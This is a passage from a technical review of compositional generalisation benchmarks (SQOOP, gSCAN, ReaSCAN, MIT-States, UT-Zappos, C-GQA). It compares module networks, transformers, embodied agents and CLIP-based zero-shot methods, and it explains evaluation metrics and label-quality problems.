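The researchers had chosen both the layout and the parametrisation by hand, so they next fixed one and tried to have the network learn the other.

For the layout, they gave the network both a tree and a chain and let it learn how much to rely on each:

P(yes) = P(tree) × P(yes | tree) + P(chain) × P(yes | chain)

They started P(tree) at 10%, 50% or 90%. They also used two types of module, one with separate weights for each symbol and one that shares most of its weights across symbols. These are the average results with one partner:

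| Type of module | P(tree) at the start | P(tree) after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate weights | 10% | 8% | 31.9% |
| separate weights | 50% | 56% | 1.6% |
| separate weights | 90% | 96% | 0.2% |
| shared weights | 10% | 0% | 47.5% |
| shared weights | 50% | 94% | 0.8% |
| shared weights | 90% | 100% | 0.4% |

Networks that started at 10% never learned to use the tree, probably because the chain can also fit the 144 training questions, so training puts little pressure on the network to switch. A more realistic task would have a huge number of possible layouts, so the right one would likely start below 10%.

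The network with separate weights made few errors even though it still relied on the chain almost half the time. In separate tests of its two halves, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The tree's answers usually outweighed the chain's, but the combined network was less confident than a pure tree.

In the parametrisation experiments, the tree was fixed and each module learned which symbols to attend to. With one partner, the average error was 27.19%, worse than MAC's. Good results depended on one module focusing on the first character and another on the second, which often didn't happen. With two partners, 9 of 10 runs were almost perfect, whereas only 1 of 10 MAC runs got below 1% error. With a fixed tree, slightly more varied questions were thus usually enough for the modules to learn what to attend to.

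### Does the tree give the answer away?

Every SQOOP question asks about two objects and a relation, and the tree has two modules for finding objects and one for comparing them. The researchers also told each module which symbol to use. One could object that they had solved the compositional part of the problem themselves, so the network only had to learn what the characters look like and what "left of" means. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, acknowledge that the module networks can't be compared directly with FiLM and MAC, because the module networks receive the best possible layout.

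Bahdanau and colleagues agree that their tree required a lot of knowledge about the task, so they tried to remove some of that knowledge. They conclude that modular structure helps a great deal when it is right, but that replacing hand-made parts with learnable ones may not be enough. They think training may also need something that steers the model towards compositional solutions. They argue that this is especially relevant to real data, which nearly always contains accidental regularities like those between partners in SQOOP.

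The objection is correct about the comparison between the tree and MAC. It is weaker against the comparison with the chain, which received just as much help with the parametrisation and still failed.

In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tried to steer training using a theory from cognitive science that languages become more regular because each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one said. In their system, one network writes layouts and another carries them out. A new layout-writer periodically replaces the old one and learns from a sample of its layouts. The researchers cut this learning short, so regular patterns are more likely to survive than arbitrary ones.

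They tested the method on questions about simple shapes, using question templates absent from training. It raised accuracy from 60.5% to 85.8% with 20 correct layouts as examples, and from 69.2% to 97.1% with 135. The method therefore greatly reduces how much structure people have to supply, but the researchers say that learning the layouts without any examples was not yet feasible.

### How finely to divide the modules

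Even with the right layout, a designer has to decide how specialised the modules should be. A network could have one module for everything, a separate module for every word, or something in between, such as one module for all colours and another for all spatial relations. D'Amario and colleagues compared these options, always supplying the correct layout. They varied the specialisation in the middle of the network, where the earlier work had put its modules, as well as in the image encoder, which turns pixels into features, and in the final classifier.

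Most of the experiments used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, with many of the 450 combinations missing from training. All the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. The networks that did best on new combinations had a separate image encoder for each group of related tasks, and in some cases they scored about 15 points higher than others. Dividing the encoder further, with one for each colour and each digit, made the results worse. A shortage of data for each module doesn't seem to be the reason, because the pattern was the same with ten times as many images.

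The same change, using separate encoders for colour, shape and other groups of tasks, also helped on CoGenT. It raised a module network's accuracy on Condition B from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered its accuracy on familiar combinations from 98.0% to 94.4%. The advantage may not be general. *D3* (2023), a later study of visual question answering, found that this design did worse than MAC and an ordinary module network, and so left it out of some experiments.

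### Bias in the images

In the original SQOOP, the training questions are biased but the images are not. D'Amario and colleagues made a version with only two characters per image, the ones in the question. In training, each character appeared with only one other. The table gives average accuracy on new pairs:

| Model | Five characters per image | Two characters per image |
|---|---|---|
| tree, separate weights for each symbol | 99.96% | 88.5% |
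| tree, shared weights | 99.8% | 84% |
| MAC | 84% | 66% |
| FiLM | 70% | 77% |

The right layout no longer guaranteed success. If D appears only with G in training, a module for finding D never has to distinguish it from anything else, and it may fail when D appears with another character. The tree keeps the symbols in the question separate, but it can't make up for pairs missing from the training images.

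FiLM probably improved because the images contain only two characters. With no distractors, "Is D left of G?" has the same answer as "Is D on the left?", so a model can ignore the last symbol and still answer correctly. This shortcut makes the version easier, although it is harder in another way, so its scores don't isolate the effect of biased images.

### Later models

Researchers still use SQOOP to test small networks trained from scratch. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) designed a network that isn't given a layout. Its modules divide up the image among themselves and exchange messages through one shared channel. With one partner, it scored 72.9%, 5.1 points above the next best model in a comparison that included FiLM and a transformer. They didn't test MAC, which averaged higher in 2018, at about 86%, though under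 different training conditions. They also left out module networks, because those do well on SQOOP only when people supply both the layout and the parametrisation. No network in the comparison came close to the tree's score.

A general-purpose network can nevertheless develop a part that works for any object. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small dual encoders on images made of a single row of ten pixels, with one pixel per object. Five of the objects appeared alone in training but never in a pair. The models could still match pairs of these objects to captions such as "X is on the left of Y" if the training pairs included enough different objects. Showing the objects in more positions made little difference.

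In a simplified model, one part of the attention mechanism had learned to focus on the right-hand object, largely regardless of what it was. When the researchers removed the position information this relied on, the model could hardly tell left from right. Training had thus produced something similar to what the tree's designers built by hand. However, the training data had included every ordered pair of the other objects, far more variety than one partner per object.

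Many generative vision-language models in use today are of the generic kind. The survey *Explain Before You Answer* (2025) classes the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families as "monolithic" because they go from image and question to answer without explicit intermediate steps. Models that write out their reasoning fit this description less well. SQOOP's split can't be applied to any of these models, because nobody can go back and limit their training data to one partner per letter.

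In *LRR-Bench*, Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025) instead tested such models on newly generated images that could not have been in their training data. The questions were about where an object was in the image, such as left or right, and how things moved or rotated. People were nearly perfect on all the tasks, but mid-2025 models matched them only on the two simplest.

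## gSCAN: following instructions in a grid world

In gSCAN, short for "grounded SCAN", a model reads a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously" and generates the sequence of actions needed to carry it out. A test can therefore require new combinations in the output as well as in the input, unlike in CLEVR and SQOOP, where a model answers each question with a single word.

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) based gSCAN on SCAN, an earlier dataset that has commands but no scenes. In SCAN, "walk left" always means turning left and walking, whereas in gSCAN the correct actions depend on the scene. For example, the same circle may be "the small circle" in one scene and "the large circle" in another.

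### The task

Each scene is a grid, usually 6 × 6 cells, with an agent and up to 12 objects. The objects are circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The agent can walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right. A command consists of a verb, a description of the target and sometimes an adverb, which changes how the agent moves:

- "hesitantly": stay put after each step
- "cautiously": look both ways before each step (turn left, right, right, left)
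- "while spinning": turn left four times before each step
- "while zigzagging": alternate between horizontal and vertical steps

If the target is two cells straight ahead and the command is to walk to it cautiously, the correct output has ten actions: left, right, right, left, walk, and then the same five again. Models train on 367,933 examples that include the correct actions. In the test, an answer is counted as correct only if the whole sequence is correct.

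### Symbols instead of pixels

The model receives the grid as 16 numbers per cell rather than as a picture: four for colour, three for shape, four for size, and five for the agent's position and heading. For a red square, the "red" and "square" entries are 1, and the entries for other colours and shapes are 0.

Colour and shape are therefore already separate when they reach the model. NS-VQA's errors in CoGenT probably came from failing to separate the two. gSCAN doesn't test whether a model can recognise objects in an image or separate an unfamiliar object's colour from its shape.

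Ruis and colleagues expected pixels to only make the task harder. Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, later made a version with images and more natural wording. With the wording unchanged, replacing symbolic grids with images lowered a transformer's accuracy from 99% to 89% on new red squares and from 98% to 83% on relative size. The images still showed a simple grid, so these results give little evidence about performance on photographs.

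### What each split withholds

The baseline model has one network that encodes the command, one that encodes the grid and one that generates the actions. It scored 97.7% on a random split, so it could learn the task. The other splits withhold specific kinds of examples from training.

**New colour-shape pairs.** This test has two versions. In the first, yellow squares are often targets in training, but the commands never include their colour. The test then uses phrases such as "the small yellow square". The baseline averaged 55.0%, with a standard deviation of 39 points between runs. In the second, red squares appear in training only as background objects and become targets in the test. The baseline scored 23.5%. On commands with the phrase "the red square", it scored 8.5%, worse than walking to a random object (16.7%).

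Ruis and colleagues also tried GECA, a program that creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. It can turn "walk to a red circle" into "walk to a red square" and change the grid to match. This raised the score on red squares to 78.8%, but the model was then training on the withheld combination, as with the swapped words in CLEVR. On yellow squares, the model scored only 34.9% with GECA.

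**Relative size.** Training commands refer to a target circle of size 2 as "the circle", or as "the big circle" when the other circle is smaller, but never as "small". In the test, the size-2 circle is the smallest one and the command refers to it as "small". The baseline scored 35.0%. When the command also gave the colour, the baseline scored 53%, which is about chance because the scene always contains two circles of that colour in different sizes.

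**Weight.** Objects of sizes 3 and 4 are heavy, so the agent must push or pull twice to move them one cell. The training data has no examples of pushing squares of size 3, but it includes pulling them and pushing circles and cylinders of that size. The baseline scored 92.5% on the left-out pushes, close to its 96.6% on ordinary "push" commands.

**A new direction.** In training, the target is never south-west of the agent, although the agent often walks south or west. The baseline got every test command wrong. It attended to the correct cell, but it typically walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. It ended in the right row or column 63% of the time.

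Training contains more than 66,000 commands with the adverb "while spinning" and more than 68,000 with the verb "pull", but none with both. The baseline scored 22.7% on test commands that combine the two.

One gSCAN test measures whether a model can learn the adverb "cautiously" from a few training examples. The baseline scored 0% after one example, 0.5% after five, 2.0% after ten and 4.6% after fifty. Even with fifty, only about one in 7,000 training examples contained the word, so the model had little chance to learn it.

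To test generalisation to longer action sequences, Ruis and colleagues trained a separate model on a 12 × 12 grid, using only sequences of up to 15 actions. It scored 95.0% on new sequences within that limit, 19.3% on sequences of 16 actions and 1.7% on sequences of 17. Across all sequences longer than 15 actions, which had up to 47, it scored 2.1%.

### Cross-modal attention

A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, nearly solved five of the eight tests they tried, including the random split. They used a transformer with cross-modal attention, which lets each word draw on information from the grid and each cell draw on information from the command. Earlier models used attention in only one direction, from the command to the grid.

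| What the test withholds | Baseline (Ruis and colleagues) | Cross-modal attention (Qiu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (random split) | 97.69% | 99.95% |
| the phrase "yellow square" | 54.96% | 99.90% |
| red squares as targets | 23.51% | 99.25% |
| "small" for a circle of size 2 | 35.02% | 99.02% |
| pushing a square of size 3 | 92.52% | 99.98% |
| targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
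| "pull" with "while spinning" | 22.70% | 22.16% |
| all but one example of "cautiously" | 0% | 0% |
| sequences of more than 15 actions | 2.10% | not tested |

Without cross-modal attention, accuracy fell to about 31% on yellow squares, 32% on red squares and 43% on relative size. This general-purpose network therefore needed a good way to connect words with objects, though not a hand-made layout like the one in SQOOP.

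In the two adverb tests that remained unsolved, the model usually found the target but took the wrong actions along the way. It ended in the right cell for 88% of the "pull while spinning" commands and 98% of the "cautiously" commands. Spilsbury and colleagues distinguish between inductive tests, in which the input is new but the output is of a familiar kind, and productive tests, in which the output contains a new pattern. The transformer solved the inductive tests but failed the productive ones, a weakness that tests with one-word answers can't detect.

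The transformer also needed a lot of data, even though gSCAN's commands use only 18 different words. On most splits, its accuracy fell sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the training set, or roughly 150,000 examples.

### ReaSCAN: commands whose structure matters

In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Kreiss and colleagues (2021) argued that a model can do well on gSCAN while ignoring much of the command's structure. The words of "walk to the red square cautiously" fit together in only one sensible way, so a model can follow the command without using word order. Many commands also contain more information than a model needs. In the yellow-square test, only 62.7% of the examples require both the colour and the shape. The colour alone is enough to find the target in another 25.2%, and the shape alone is enough in 10.6%. Most of the other objects in a scene are also too different from the target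 for a model to confuse them with it.

ReaSCAN has longer commands, such as "push the yellow circle that is in the same column as a red square", and carefully chosen distractors. Some distractors match the description except for one property. Others match only one of two relative clauses, or would be the target if two descriptions in the command were swapped. A model that ignores part of the command or its word order is therefore likely to choose the wrong object.

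The distractors made a large difference. On a random split of commands with two relative clauses, a version of the gSCAN baseline scored 52.8%. When Wu and colleagues replaced the chosen distractors with random ones, it scored 89.8%. Their stronger model, a graph network, passes information between the objects in a scene. This type of network had averaged 80.3% on gSCAN's red squares but scored 42.1% on ReaSCAN's.

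Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, did much better with a modified version of Qiu and colleagues' transformer:

| What ReaSCAN withholds | Baseline | Graph network | Modified transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the phrase "yellow square" | 50.4% | 92.3% | 99.6% |
| red squares as targets | 14.7% | 42.1% | 93.1% |
| the phrase "small cylinder" | 51.0% | 87.5% | 98.9% |
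| a small red circle with a big blue square | 52.2% | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| "same size as" with "inside of" | 39.4% | 52.8% | 86.0% |
| a third relative clause | 49.7% | 57.0% | 76.3% |
| a relative clause inside another | 25.7% | 22.1% | 27.3% |

One of their changes fixed a binding problem in the data. ReaSCAN has boxes that can contain other objects. When a box and an object shared a cell, the model received the sum of the two vectors, and the sum didn't show which colour or size belonged to the box. Giving the box its own entries raised the score on the "inside of" test from 72.7% to 86.0%.

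Finding the target was the main difficulty. When Sikarwar and colleagues told the model which cell the target was in, it scored 99.9% on every split. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) therefore uses ReaSCAN to measure only whether a model finds the right object.

They also showed that the last test in the table is unfair. In "the red square that is in the same row as the blue cylinder *and* in the same column as a green circle", the square has to be in the same column as the green circle. If "that is" replaces "and", the cylinder has to be in that column instead. The training commands never show this difference, so a model can reasonably treat the two phrases as equivalent. When the training data did include the necessary information, transformers could handle the deeper structure.

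### Generating demonstrations for a new command

Spilsbury and colleagues made progress on "pull while spinning" with a method called DemoGen. Before it carries out a new command, it creates examples of similar commands in the same scene. For "pull the red circle while spinning", it works like this:

1. A small language model masks some words of the command and fills the gaps, which produces commands such as "push the red circle while spinning" and "pull the red circle hesitantly".
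2. The system removes duplicates and the original command, and keeps the 16 that seem most typical of the training data.
3. A transformer trained on the ordinary training set writes the actions for each of these commands.
4. A second transformer receives the scene, the 16 demonstrations and the original command, and writes the final actions.

The second transformer learns from the demonstrations in context. To make it rely on them, the researchers shuffled the names of the actions at every training step. The same symbol might mean "turn left" in one step and "walk" in the next, so the network had to work out the meanings from the demonstrations.

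DemoGen scored 80% on "pull while spinning", compared with 22% for an ordinary transformer. When GPT-3.5 reworded the commands, DemoGen scored 59% and the ordinary transformer 19%. Fine-tuning the ordinary transformer on the same demonstrations left it at 22%, so the benefit came from having them in context. Without the shuffling, DemoGen scored 18%. The demonstrations also had to match the scene and the command. Using the most relevant examples from the training set instead gave 56%, and removing all demonstrations with the right adverb lowered the score to 30%.

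However, the shuffling also makes the test easier. The training data has many examples of spinning and then pushing, which match the test pattern exactly if "push" and "pull" swap names. For "cautiously", only 0.0001% of the training data has the right pattern under any renaming, and DemoGen still scored 0%. It scored 3% on targets to the south-west. The method can apply a familiar pattern to a different action, but it has not been shown to produce an entirely new pattern. It also did worse than the ordinary transformer on ReaSCAN commands with a third relative clause, scoring 28% against 67%.

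Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, wrote the rules by hand. In their system, GPT-3 translates the command into logical facts, and a logic program uses the rules to work out the actions. The system scored 100% on gSCAN's splits, which shows that GPT-3 could interpret the commands, but not that a network can learn the rules from examples.

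Spilsbury and colleagues also gave ChatGPT descriptions of the scene and a few examples. It did very poorly and often made up actions. That version is now several generations old, so its failure is weak evidence about current models.

### Learning by moving around a room

gSCAN's models learn by copying correct sequences and see the whole grid from above. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, studied an agent that learns by trial and error in a simulated 3D room. It sees the room in pixels from a first-person view and gets a reward for following an instruction correctly.

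The agent learned to find many kinds of object but to lift only some of them. It then lifted the others almost perfectly. In a similar test, it learned to lift all the objects but to put only some of them on a bed or tray, and it succeeded with the others more than 90% of the time. These results resemble those of gSCAN's weight test, in which the baseline also applied a familiar verb to a new object. Lifting was fairly easy to generalise, though, because the movements did not depend on the object's shape.

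Negation was harder. The agent learned to find every object, but it learned negated instructions, such as "find something that is not a box", for only some objects. The room held two objects, so guessing would score 50%. On new negated instructions, the agent scored 40% after training with 6 negated words, 60% with 40 and 78% with 100. With only 6, it may have learned that "not a box" meant one of the other five objects. As in SQOOP, more varied training made such narrow solutions less useful.

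To test whether the surroundings mattered, Hill and colleagues built a 2D grid version of the task of putting objects on a bed. In both versions, the agent trained with three objects and was tested on seven others. It scored 40% in the grid and 63% in the 3D room. When the agent could see only the 5 × 5 cells around itself, its score in the grid rose to 60%. Control experiments showed that hiding part of the grid did not produce this improvement by itself. The likely reason is that the agent was always in the same place in its own view, so an object two cells ahead looked the same wherever the agent was in the grid.

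Varied views of the objects also helped. A network trained to choose between two objects in a still image, given an instruction such as "find a red ball", scored 80% on new pairs of colour and shape. An agent with an almost identical network, which could walk up to the objects, scored 100%. The agent saw each object from many distances and angles, but it also saw more images and learned from rewards instead of labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

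These findings suggest that some failures in simple grids come partly from the grids themselves. They don't explain all of gSCAN's results, since Qiu and colleagues nearly solved several splits without changing the agent's view. Hill and colleagues didn't test how quickly an agent can learn a new word, but later work showed that a similar agent could learn an object's name from one exposure.

### Determiners and prepositions

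Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, used a similar agent to study words for quantities and relations. Their 3D room has four groups of coloured shapes, and the agent has to walk to the group that matches the instruction. "Few" means two or three objects, "some" means four to six and "many" means seven to nine. "This" and "that" depend on how close the object is to a figure of a man in the room. The study also covers prepositions, including "above", "behind" and "between".

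They withheld some pairings of these words with shapes, then trained the agent until it succeeded 80% of the time on the remaining instructions. On the withheld ones, it scored 76–79%. Guessing would give 25%. An agent that ignored determiners could reach about 50%, because usually only one of the three wrong groups has the right colour and shape. The agent was therefore using the determiners, but it did not have to parse a sentence, because it received each instruction as a fixed series of codes with separate places for the determiner, colour and shape.

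The agent learned prepositions faster when they were introduced gradually. When it trained on all eight at once, it still hadn't reached 80% after 3.5 million attempts, and it scored 25% on the withheld instructions. When it started with two prepositions, then moved to four and then to all eight, it reached 80% after 2.18 million attempts.

Lin and colleagues then combined both kinds of word in instructions such as "a red cube above many black cubes". An agent that had already learned the prepositions trained on these instructions for another 100,000 attempts and then succeeded 53% of the time. They call this few-shot learning despite the large number of attempts. But the agent could not have practised every training instruction, because there were 120,000 different ones.

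## Unseen attribute-object pairs in photographs

Compositional zero-shot learning is the task of labelling photographs with new combinations of familiar attributes and objects. For example, a model trains on pictures of sliced bread and whole apples, and then has to recognise a sliced apple. Like the tests with coloured blocks, these tests leave some combinations out of training, but slicing an object changes how it looks far more than changing its colour does.

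In one respect, the task is easier than CLEVR: each photograph has a single label, so a good score is no evidence of binding.

### Three collections of photographs

Most papers use the same three datasets. MIT-States shows everyday things in different conditions, such as "mashed potato" and "eroded trail". UT-Zappos shows shoes from a catalogue, labelled by material and type, such as "leather sandal". *Learning Graph Embeddings for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (Naeem, Xian and colleagues, 2021) introduced the third, C-GQA, which is built from GQA, a large collection of questions about photographs. Its labels include "tiled floor" and "white shirt".

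Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, give these counts for the versions now in use:

| | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| attributes | 115 | 16 | 413 |
| objects | 245 | 12 | 674 |
| seen pairs (in training) | 1,262 | 83 | 5,592 |
| unseen pairs (in the test) | 400 | 18 | 923 |
| all possible pairs | 28,175 | 192 | 278,362 |
| training images | 30,338 | 22,998 | 26,920 |

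Researchers tune their models on a separate set of unseen pairs, so the test pairs stay new. C-GQA is the hardest of the three datasets, partly because it averages fewer than five training images per seen pair, compared with about 24 for MIT-States and 277 for UT-Zappos.

### How the score works

Early papers measured accuracy only on photographs of unseen pairs. Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning*, argued that such results are hard to compare because a method can gain accuracy on unseen pairs by losing it on seen ones. They proposed a generalised zero-shot test with photographs of both seen and unseen pairs. On this test, simple baselines did about as well as more recent methods, or better.

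Training only ever rewards a model for choosing seen pairs, so it tends to choose one even when an unseen pair is right. The test corrects for this tendency by different amounts and measures accuracy each time:

1. The model gives every candidate pair a score for each photograph.
2. The researchers add the same number *b*, called the calibration bias, to the score of every unseen pair. The pair with the highest total is the model's answer.
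3. They calculate *S*, the accuracy on photographs of seen pairs, and *U*, the accuracy on photographs of unseen pairs.
4. They repeat this for values of *b* from very negative, where the model chooses only seen pairs, to very large, where it chooses only unseen ones.
5. They plot *U* against *S* and report the area under the curve (AUC), along with the highest value of the harmonic mean, 2*SU* / (*S* + *U*).

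Here is an example with invented numbers. A model gives two photographs these scores:

| Candidate | Photograph of a sliced apple | Photograph of a whole apple |
|---|---|---|
| whole apple (seen) | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| sliced bread (seen) | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| sliced apple (unseen) | 6.5 | 6.4 |

With no bias, the model answers "whole apple" both times, which is wrong for the first photograph. A bias of 0.6 raises "sliced apple" to 7.1 and 7.0, so both answers are right. With a bias of 1, it rises to 7.5 and 7.4, and the model now gets the whole apple wrong. Over a full set of test photographs, the results might look like this (also invented):

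| Bias | Accuracy on seen pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| very negative | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 28.6% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 28.6% |
| very large | 0% | 55% | 0% |

The best harmonic mean is 40%. Joining the five points with straight lines gives an AUC of 23.5%. AUCs usually look low, but they are not the percentage of photographs the model gets right. In this example, the AUC could not exceed 60% × 55% = 33%, even if correcting for the bias caused no loss of accuracy.

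Papers also report the two extremes, as the best accuracy on seen pairs and the best accuracy on unseen pairs. These accuracies are not directly comparable because the model chooses from different numbers of options. On MIT-States, it chooses among 1,262 seen pairs or 400 unseen pairs. Liu and colleagues report that CLIP, with no training on the dataset, gets 30.2% of the seen pairs and 46.0% of the unseen ones. Since CLIP was not trained on the dataset's seen pairs, the difference probably comes mostly from the shorter list of unseen pairs.

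### Closed world and open world

In the closed-world version of the test, the candidates are the seen pairs and the unseen pairs that appear in the test. This gives the model a substantial hint, because the list includes "sliced apple" but not "diced highway". In the open-world version, the candidates are all possible pairs of an attribute and an object. The test photographs stay the same, as *Graph-guided Cross-composition Feature Disentanglement for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (2024) points out, but the number of candidates grows from 1,662 to 28,175 on MIT-States and from 6,515 to 278,362 on C-GQA.

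The best accuracy that Liu and colleagues achieved on unseen pairs shows how much this matters:

| | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 55.4% | 20.7% |
| UT-Zappos | 77.8% | 61.7% |
| C-GQA | 42.8% | 11.0% |

Performance drops least on UT-Zappos because its list of candidate pairs only grows from 101 to 192. The drops are large even after the researchers filter out implausible combinations. The model's best accuracy on seen pairs is the same in both versions because it is measured when the model chooses only among seen pairs.

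### From separate classifiers to learned prompts

The simplest method is to train one classifier for attributes and another for objects, then combine their predictions. Naeem and colleagues argue that this tends to overfit to the training pairs, because a sliced apple and a sliced loaf look so different that "sliced" has no single appearance to learn.

Later methods therefore learned a composition function *G*, which turns an attribute and an object into one vector for the pair. The model compares this with a vector *F* for the image:

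score = *F*(image) · *G*(attribute, object)

*G* can produce a vector for any pair, including pairs with no training images. One method from 2018 represents each object as a vector and each attribute as a matrix, so the vector for "sliced apple" is the "sliced" matrix times the "apple" vector. Purushwalkam and colleagues used small modules, as in the networks for SQOOP, and let the attribute and object determine how strongly the modules connect to one another.

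Naeem and colleagues arranged all the attributes, objects and pairs in a graph. "Old dog" is linked to "old", which is also linked to "old car", and to "dog", which is also linked to "cute dog". Each item starts with a vector that reflects how people use the words in ordinary text. A two-layer network then repeatedly mixes each vector with those of its neighbours, so the vector for "old dog" gains information from "old car" and "cute dog" even without photographs of old dogs.

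CLIP made another approach possible because it can compare a photograph with the text "a photo of sliced apple" without any training on these datasets. A method called CSP improves on this by learning new vectors for the attribute and object words, as Tian, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *DIFFCZSL*. The prompt becomes "a photo of [sliced] [apple]", where the brackets mark learned vectors. Training adjusts only these vectors, not CLIP's two encoders. CSP learns the vector for "sliced" from photographs of sliced bread and other sliced things, and the one for "apple" from photographs of other apples. At test time, the model puts both vectors in the same prompt.

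GIPCOL, which Xu (2024) describes in the thesis *Grounded Compositional Concept Learning*, also learns the opening words of the prompt. It computes the vectors for attributes and objects with a graph network, so related pairs influence one another. Most later methods score the attribute, the object and the pair in separate branches, then combine the scores.

The table shows the closed-world AUC of several methods. The first three rows are from Naeem and colleagues, who used an earlier and larger version of C-GQA, and the others are from Liu and colleagues.

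| Method | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| attributes as matrices (2018) | 1.6% | 25.9% | 0.3% |
| modular network (2019) | 2.9% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| graph network (2021) | 6.5% | 33.5% | 3.6% |
| CLIP, with no further training (2021) | 11.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| CSP (2023) | 19.4% | 33.0% | 6.2% |
| Troika, with three branches (2024) | 22.1% | 41.7% | 12.4% |
| Shift by Analogy (2026) | 24.3% | 45.5% | 17.3% |

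AUC can rise with little improvement in generalisation. On C-GQA, CSP raised CLIP's best accuracy on seen pairs from 7.5% to 28.8%, but on unseen pairs only from 25.0% to 26.8%, so most of its improvement came from learning the training pairs. Later methods improved more on unseen pairs, and Shift by Analogy reached 42.8%.

### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, report the highest scores on UT-Zappos and in all three open-world tests. These are the best AUCs from each year:

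| | Closed world, 2025 | Closed world, 2026 | Open world, 2025 | Open world, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 23.8% (ClusPro) | 24.3% (Shift by Analogy) | 9.3% (ClusPro) | 11.0% (PRISM) |
| UT-Zappos | 48.3% (TOMCAT) | 53.7% (PRISM) | 43.7% (TOMCAT) | 49.7% (PRISM) |
| C-GQA | 16.0% (TOMCAT) | 17.3% (Shift by Analogy) | 4.4% (VP-CMJL) | 5.5% (PRISM) |

TOMCAT and PRISM have an advantage over the others because they keep learning during the test. PRISM predicts a label for each photograph, then stores the image features under that label and uses them to adjust its vectors for pairs, attributes and objects. It never receives the correct labels, but it still learns from photographs of the unseen pairs, which a strict zero-shot test would not allow. With this learning switched off, its closed-world AUC on UT-Zappos falls from 53.7% to 43.6%, below several methods that do not learn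 during the test. On MIT-States, it falls only from 23.3% to 22.2%.

Small differences in score between methods mean little. Wang and colleagues list a published AUC of 46.8% on UT-Zappos for *FlowComposer* (2026), but Liu and colleagues got 36.7% when they reproduced the method. Even the number of closed-world candidates varies between papers. Wang and colleagues count 7,767 on C-GQA, while Liu and colleagues count 6,515.

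All of these systems are based on CLIP. Generative vision-language models don't fit the test well because they write an answer instead of scoring every candidate. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) let such models describe each photograph freely, then used CLIP's text encoder to find the label closest in meaning to the description (*Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*). Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the five models they tested without further training, had an AUC of 10.9% on MIT-States and 5.2% on C-GQA. Unmodified CLIP had 11.0% and 1.4%.

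They then trained the Qwen model to name the object, name the attribute, and use each to check the other, which raised its scores to 11.5% and 7.3%. The format may partly explain the low scores, because a correct description can still be closer to a wrong label than to the right one. The models were also small, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading assistants.

### Wrong and incomplete labels

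MIT-States consists of photographs collected with an old search engine, and people checked few of the labels. Naeem and colleagues show one picture labelled "thawed meat" that contains no meat. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study with human raters that estimated the label noise at roughly 70%. Many of the doubtful labels must still be related to the picture, since the best models choose the official label more than half the time when the only options are unseen pairs. But with this much noise, a difference of a point or two on MIT-States is weak evidence that one method generalises better than another.

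UT-Zappos has a different problem. Its materials include both leather and faux leather, which can look the same in a photograph.

C-GQA, which has cleaner labels, was partly a response to these problems. *WARM-CAT* (2026) used a new set of clothing photographs called C-Fashion and a refined version of MIT-States with 14,079 images, about a quarter of the original number.

Several labels can be true of the same photograph, and cleaning the labels doesn't fix this. A cat may be small, old and fluffy, but only one of these words counts as correct. Liu and colleagues count "large tree" as an error where the label is "tall tree", and "wet basement" where it is "damp basement". When Purushwalkam and colleagues accepted the official label anywhere in their model's top three answers, its AUC on MIT-States rose from 2.9% to 11.5%. The increase suggests that many of the errors were near misses, though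 some of it would occur on any test. A model can also improve its score without getting better at compositional generalisation, by learning which of several true words the annotators prefer.

### Attributes that look different on different objects

A red cube has the same red as a red cylinder, but a wet road looks very different from a wet cat. "Wet cat" is therefore arguably not a new combination of familiar parts, because pictures of wet roads don't show what water does to fur. A model that fails on "wet cat" may lack information about the world rather than the ability to combine what it knows.

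Shift by Analogy tries to fill in the missing information from related pairs. CLIP's vector for a text differs from its vectors for matching images, and Liu and colleagues calculate this difference, *r*, for every seen pair. For an unseen pair such as "sliced bread", they estimate it like this:

*r*(sliced bread) ≈ *r*(sliced tomato) − *r*(fresh tomato) + *r*(fresh bread)

The first two terms capture how slicing changes a tomato, and the third applies that change to bread. The method averages all such estimates and adds the result to the text vector for "sliced bread". After a learned correction, the sum predicts roughly where photographs of sliced bread should lie.

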